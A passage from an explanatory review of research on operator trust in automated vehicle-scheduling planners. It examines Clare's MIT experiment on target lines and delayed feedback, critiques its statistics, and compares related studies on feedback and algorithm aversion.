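Trust rose for some participants. One trusted the planner more after seeing assignments change to match new priorities, which suggests that people will accept an unexpected plan more readily if they can see what caused it. Clare recommends giving operators the reasons for a planner's decisions, instead of leaving them to work out the software's logic themselves. Another participant found it easier just to trust the planner when a lot was happening, though this may have been reliance under pressure more than trust.

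Expectations formed outside the laboratory may also have affected trust. The five participants with military experience averaged 0.8 on the final trust survey, compared with 14.3 for the others, on a scale from −28 to 44. Clare suggests that military personnel may be warier because mistakes in their work can endanger colleagues. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085), and five people are too few to support a general claim.

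### Later ideas for setting expectations

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a different kind of priming, in which people fill in a survey of their trust in the robots before a mission, then learn how the robots make decisions and where they might fail. This would give them specific knowledge, whereas the comments in the MIT experiment mainly gave operators other people's opinions. An operator can use the knowledge that the planner searches only four waypoints ahead to decide where to help it, but may start doubting everything it does after reading only that it makes poor decisions.

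Webb and Hunt also want teams to manage trust during the mission. If trust falls below what a task requires, a robot might explain itself or hand over more control. If trust is too high, the robot might warn people that the next task could exceed its abilities, a step they call trust dampening. The level of trust needed depends on the task, and may be higher near civilians than in an empty building.

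Their chapter proposes the priming but does not test it. As evidence that advance information can work, they cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in which what people learned about a chatbot beforehand changed how trustworthy and capable they thought it was.

Managing trust during a mission would require measuring it. Webb and Hunt reject survey windows like those in the MIT experiment because they would be unwelcome in a dangerous mission. They suggest using behaviour instead, and note that fewer interventions may be a sign of greater trust. But if a planner like the one at MIT responded to every burst of search tasks by trying to restore the operator's trust, it might discourage the interventions that make up for its weaknesses.

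Interventions may themselves affect trust. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) models people's trust in a robot arm they supervise as it collects objects. In the model, trust after each attempt depends on trust before the attempt and on what happened during it. Successes raised or maintained trust, while failures and human interruptions lowered it. Trust also rose when the robot asked for help.

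If the same effect occurs with schedulers, an operator who overrides the planner would trust it less afterwards and might override it more. In the MIT model, by contrast, interventions improve performance, which helps trust recover. The robot-arm result also suggests that a planner could get an operator's help without waiting for her to lose trust, for example by asking her which distant area to search next.

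Experience can also raise expectations. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions with real robots, some run by a human-robot team and others by the robots alone. In interviews, operators described moving from close management to trusting the robots' autonomy, and one recalled an earlier run when intervening had done more harm than good. An operator also suggested that newcomers first watch the robots work without help. A newcomer to a vehicle scheduler could watch a recorded mission in which the operator accepts every plan, and see which parts of the map the vehicles leave unsearched.

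## What does a performance target on the display do to operators?

Operators who saw a high performance target felt less confident and more frustrated than those who saw a low one, but they did not search more of the map. This result comes from the same 48-person MIT experiment that tested praise and complaints. The abstract of *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* mentions only these comments, but Clare also changed the performance plot by adding a target and by delaying the feedback.

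### A red line to keep up with

Clare replaced the original plot, which compared plan scores, with one showing how much of the map the vehicles had actually searched. A blue line rose as they covered new ground. Participants could compare it with a red line, which they learned during training was the average for earlier users.

Half of the participants saw the average for the low performers in the 2012 experiment, which ended at 53.2 per cent, and the other half saw the average for the high performers, which ended at 76.6 per cent. Nobody saw the true average, which was about 62 per cent by the end of a mission.

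The low line was easy to beat, since even the "obedient" operator, who never intervened, covered 56.2 per cent of the map. Reaching the high line was much harder. By the search formula given earlier, an operator would have to add about 2.1 cells per second to the planner's own search speed, roughly four times what the average participant added.

Clare expected the high line to start the loop in the MIT model by raising operators' expectations. The wider gap between expected and actual team performance would lower their trust and lead them to intervene more. The model predicted coverage of 67.5 per cent with the high line and 62.7 per cent with the low one, a relative gain of about 8 per cent.

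That figure depended on Clare's assumption that the high line would raise people's expectations by 56 per cent. This was the difference between high and low performers when Clare fitted the model to the earlier missions. The model matched the low performers best if they began by expecting a search speed of 4.00 cells per second, and the high performers if they expected 6.25. But nobody had asked the earlier participants what they expected, and people who see a high performer's results may not come to expect the same speed.

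### Lower expectations

| | Low line | High line | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the system is performing (1 to 7) | 5.31 | 4.88 | 0.034 |
| How well they expect it to be performing (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.36 | 0.032 |
| Gap between the two ratings | 6.7% | 7.6% | 0.753 |
| Trust in the planner (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 4.81 | 0.395 |
| Mouse clicks per mission | 331 | 345 | 0.374 |
| Area coverage | 62.8% | 63.2% | 0.961 |
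| Confidence after the mission (1 to 5) | 2.88 | 2.02 | below 0.001 |

The first step in the chain of effects did not occur. People who saw the high line thought the system was performing worse, as Clare intended, but they also expected less of it. The gap between their ratings of expected and perceived performance therefore hardly changed, and neither trust nor any measure of intervention differed significantly.

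Clare attributes the lower expectations to frustration, but the wording of the survey may also have contributed. It asked participants how well they expected the system to be performing "at this moment", which could mean how well it should be doing or how well it probably was doing. An operator who has searched 30 per cent of the map when the red line stands at 45 may think the team should be doing much better, but predict that it will keep falling short. Her rating may then reflect that prediction instead of the standard she holds the team to, which is what the model depends on.

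In written comments, 79 per cent of the people who saw the high line mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw the low line. Nearly half of the low-line group wrote that the plot made them feel good or that they were doing well, and nobody in the high-line group did. Participants' confidence in their own performance was 30 per cent lower with the high line.

Three-quarters of participants said they looked at the plot often, and 58 per cent said it changed their behaviour. These proportions did not differ between the groups. With the high line, one person kept changing plans to make the blue line rise, while another gave up on the plot. With the low line, one participant admitted to having "probably slacked off", while another tried to search more whenever the blue line dipped. Such opposite reactions may have cancelled out. But if the high line had divided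 people into those who tried harder and those who gave up, their results should have been more spread out. Instead, area coverage varied slightly less in the high-line group (standard deviation 7.9 points, against 9.2).

The plot may instead have influenced which task people worked on. One participant who was ahead of the low line turned to tracking targets, while another who was behind the high line decided they had been concentrating too much on targets. The vehicles tracked known targets for slightly more of the time in the low-line group, 89.0 per cent against 86.8, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.072).

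People with the high line also responded faster to two late messages. They took an average of 12 seconds rather than 19 to answer a question in the seventeenth minute, and 21 seconds rather than 33 to add a search task that a message had requested. Clare suggests that they were concentrating harder, or that they had turned to the chat window because the search was going badly. Three similar tests earlier in the mission showed no difference.

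### Weaknesses in the comparison

Random assignment happened to put more frequent gamers in the low-line group (*p* = 0.018). Gamers also tended to give higher ratings for both expected and perceived performance, so gaming could explain some of the difference between the groups. Ratings of perceived performance were similar in the first half of the mission and differed only in the second, which looks more like an effect of the plot than of gaming. Expectations differed throughout, so gaming could more easily explain that difference.

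The *p*-values for the ratings are also too low, because Clare's tests counted each person's two missions separately. If people gave much the same ratings both times, the effective sample is 24 people in each group rather than 48 missions. The differences in perceived and expected performance would then no longer be significant, but the difference in confidence still would be. The difference in confidence also holds up best when the number of comparisons is taken into account. Clare tested the effect of the red line on 24 measures and found five significant differences, when about one would be likely by chance.

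The experiment had enough data to cast doubt on the predicted gain in coverage but not to rule it out. The high-line group did 0.4 points better, whereas the model had predicted 4.8. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 points worse to 4 points better if the missions are treated as independent, and from about 5 points worse to 5 points better if each person's two missions count as one.

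Clare later reran the model with a 13 per cent rise in expectations instead of 56 per cent, and its predictions came within one standard error of the results. The match is weak evidence for the model, because the two groups covered almost the same share of the map and any model that predicted a small effect would have fitted. The 13 per cent also comes from the small, non-significant difference in the gap between ratings, but the expectation ratings themselves fell.

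The choice of red lines limits what the experiment can show about targets in general. If coverage followed a bell curve, about 41 of the 48 low-line missions would have finished above the line, compared with only about two of the 48 high-line missions. Clare recommends trying a more achievable target, which might prompt operators to intervene without discouraging them. The experiment also had no group without a red line, so it can't show whether either target was better or worse than none.

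Both lines measured only area coverage, as did the obedient-operator benchmark. But ten minutes into each mission, participants received a message to track all targets closely, and later priorities were saving fuel and destroying hostile targets.

### Feedback two minutes late

In one of each person's two missions, the blue line lagged by 120 seconds. The model predicted that this delay would make people slower to notice a drop in performance, so they would cover 63.1 per cent of the map instead of 66.1.

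| | Up-to-date plot | Delayed plot |
|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Time that known targets were under surveillance | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Unknown targets correctly re-designated | 71.4% | 52.6% |
| Chat questions answered correctly | 64.0% | 64.7% |

Average coverage was higher with the delay, contrary to the prediction, but the difference was not significant in Clare's test (*p* = 0.486). The only measure that differed overall was how often people correctly re-designated unknown targets after a message about them. Each mission had four such targets, so the drop was at most three-quarters of a target per mission.

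It is hard to see why a delayed coverage graph would make people worse at acting on messages about targets. They answered chat questions just as accurately, and Clare found no significant difference in their actions or ratings. Re-designation was also one of 17 measures that Clare tested for an effect of the delay. Clare reports its *p*-value as 0.002 in one place and 0.003 in another, and correcting for 17 tests raises it to between 0.03 and 0.05.

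The tests of coverage and tracking have a different problem. Clare reports a *p*-value of 0.968 for tracking, which would normally mean that the two averages were almost identical, but they differ by 4.2 points. A simple paired comparison of the 48 people, based on the published averages and standard deviations, would give a *p*-value below 0.05, however closely each person's two results were related.

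The cause may be that Clare's analysis adjusted for people's scores on a questionnaire about how well they understood and managed their own learning. Unless the analyst first subtracts the average score, this kind of test can estimate the effect of the delay on someone who scored zero, and the lowest score in the experiment was 141. So the delay missions may really have had more searching and less tracking, and the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that coverage stayed the same.

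Even then, the delay may not have been the cause. The two missions used different scenarios, with different target movements and messages. Clare balanced the order of the delayed and up-to-date missions, but does not report balancing which scenario went with which plot. If the delayed plot always came with the same scenario, the change of scenario could explain all three differences in the table.

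Participants could also easily work around the delay, because the map had a "fog of war" overlay that showed, without delay, where the vehicles had recently searched. Only 11 of the 48 participants turned the overlay off, and all 11 turned it back on. Clare had no eye-tracking data to show whether people relied on the map or the plot, and suggests repeating the experiment without the overlay or with a delay in everything on the screen.

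### Other experiments with benchmarks and live feedback

Comparing people with a benchmark had milder effects in another study. In *Psychophysiological effects of incentive feedback on unmanned aircraft operators' mood and motivation*, Ebbrell and Spiridon (2018) gave 30 people a fast word-finding task, then told them how they had done against a fictional list of other people's scores. Motivation changed during the experiment, but mood did not change significantly. They suggest using such feedback in control stations for uncrewed aircraft. However, their participants did not supervise automation and got the comparison after the task, while Clare's participants could watch themselves falling behind for 20 minutes.

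Feedback on whether decisions were right has improved performance more, at least with a good aid. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to sort faulty products from sound ones by the lengths of bars. Each student had an aid that was right either 90 or 70 per cent of the time. Half the students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

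| | Sensitivity (*d′*) with feedback | Sensitivity without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| With the 90 per cent aid | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| With the 70 per cent aid | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With the better aid, students who received feedback followed its advice more and became much better at telling faulty products from sound ones. Students who used that aid without feedback did not do significantly better than people working alone. The weaker aid made students worse than they were alone, and feedback did not prevent this. Across both aids, feedback on average made students more inclined to follow advice. Students who received feedback could see that they were sometimes wrong, but did not learn to ignore an aid that was worse than they were.

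Feedback also raised students' confidence without changing their trust ratings. Clare's high line lowered confidence and also left trust about the same. Both experiments suggest that information about performance changes people's opinion of how they are doing more readily than their opinion of the automation. But Wiczorek and Meyer measured students' confidence in decisions made with the aid, so their measure may include some confidence in the aid.

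Trust can stay the same even when feedback shows that the automation is getting much better or worse. For *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) recruited 80 people online and asked them to judge whether images were mostly orange or mostly blue. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was difficult without help. Over 300 images, an aid's accuracy either rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50, in steps of ten points. Participants learned the correct answer after each image.

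Participants' trust did not follow the changes in the aid's quality. Those who began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who began with the poor one, even when it was no better than chance. Their results got worse as the aid did, which suggests they kept relying on it. Those who began with the poor aid seemed to rely on it less, and so gained less when it improved.

Holland and Neyedli think that feedback may have stabilised trust, which had fallen over time in earlier experiments without feedback. All 80 of their participants received feedback, so this explanation rests on a comparison between separate experiments. In one of the earlier experiments, reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people's use of a similar aid followed its accuracy, but trust did not differ between those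 whose aid improved and those whose aid got worse. People therefore did not need feedback to adjust their behaviour, and feedback was not enough to make them adjust their trust.

These tasks have a right answer every few seconds, so people get hundreds of chances to learn. An operator with a coverage plot gets a single line that reflects the planner's choices, her own choices and luck. If the line falls behind, she can't tell from the plot which of the three caused it.

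### When the team misses a predicted score

Participants believed that Clare's red line showed what other people had achieved, so falling behind it reflected on them as well as on the software. Many felt bad about their own performance, although some blamed the planner and wrote that the search was out of their control. If the line, at 76.6 per cent, had instead been the planner's own forecast, participants might have blamed the planner more.

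Research on forecasting suggests that operators could lose too much trust in a planner after a missed forecast. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People who had watched an algorithm perform were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human. Suppose a planner forecasts that the team will search 70 per cent of the map, and the team searches 63 per cent. If the operator could have managed only 45 per cent without the planner, she should keep using it, but the missed forecast is easier to see than the 18 percentage points the planner added.

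Holland and Neyedli's results suggest the opposite, since their participants kept trusting an aid that had become useless. One difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose a human forecaster instead, while Holland and Neyedli's participants, who were judging near-even images, had no good alternative to the aid. An operator in the MIT mission falls between these cases because she can steer the planner but not replace it. In the robot-search experiment by Williams and colleagues, roughly one in three supervisors lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. For people like them, one missed forecast early in a mission could affect how they treat every later plan.

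It would be more honest for designers to show a forecast as a range than to avoid misses by setting it very low. If similar missions usually end with 55 to 70 per cent of the map searched, an operator has reason to doubt the planner after a result of 45 but not after 63. A very low forecast would repeat the problem with Clare's low target line, which most people could beat without learning anything about how well they or the planner were doing.

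The forecast should also change when the mission does. If a commander orders the vehicles to stop searching and follow three boats, forecast coverage might fall from 70 per cent to 58. If the display still showed only the old forecast, an operator who obeyed the order would appear to be failing. Showing both forecasts, along with the order that caused the change, would let her see how much of the shortfall came from the change of plan.
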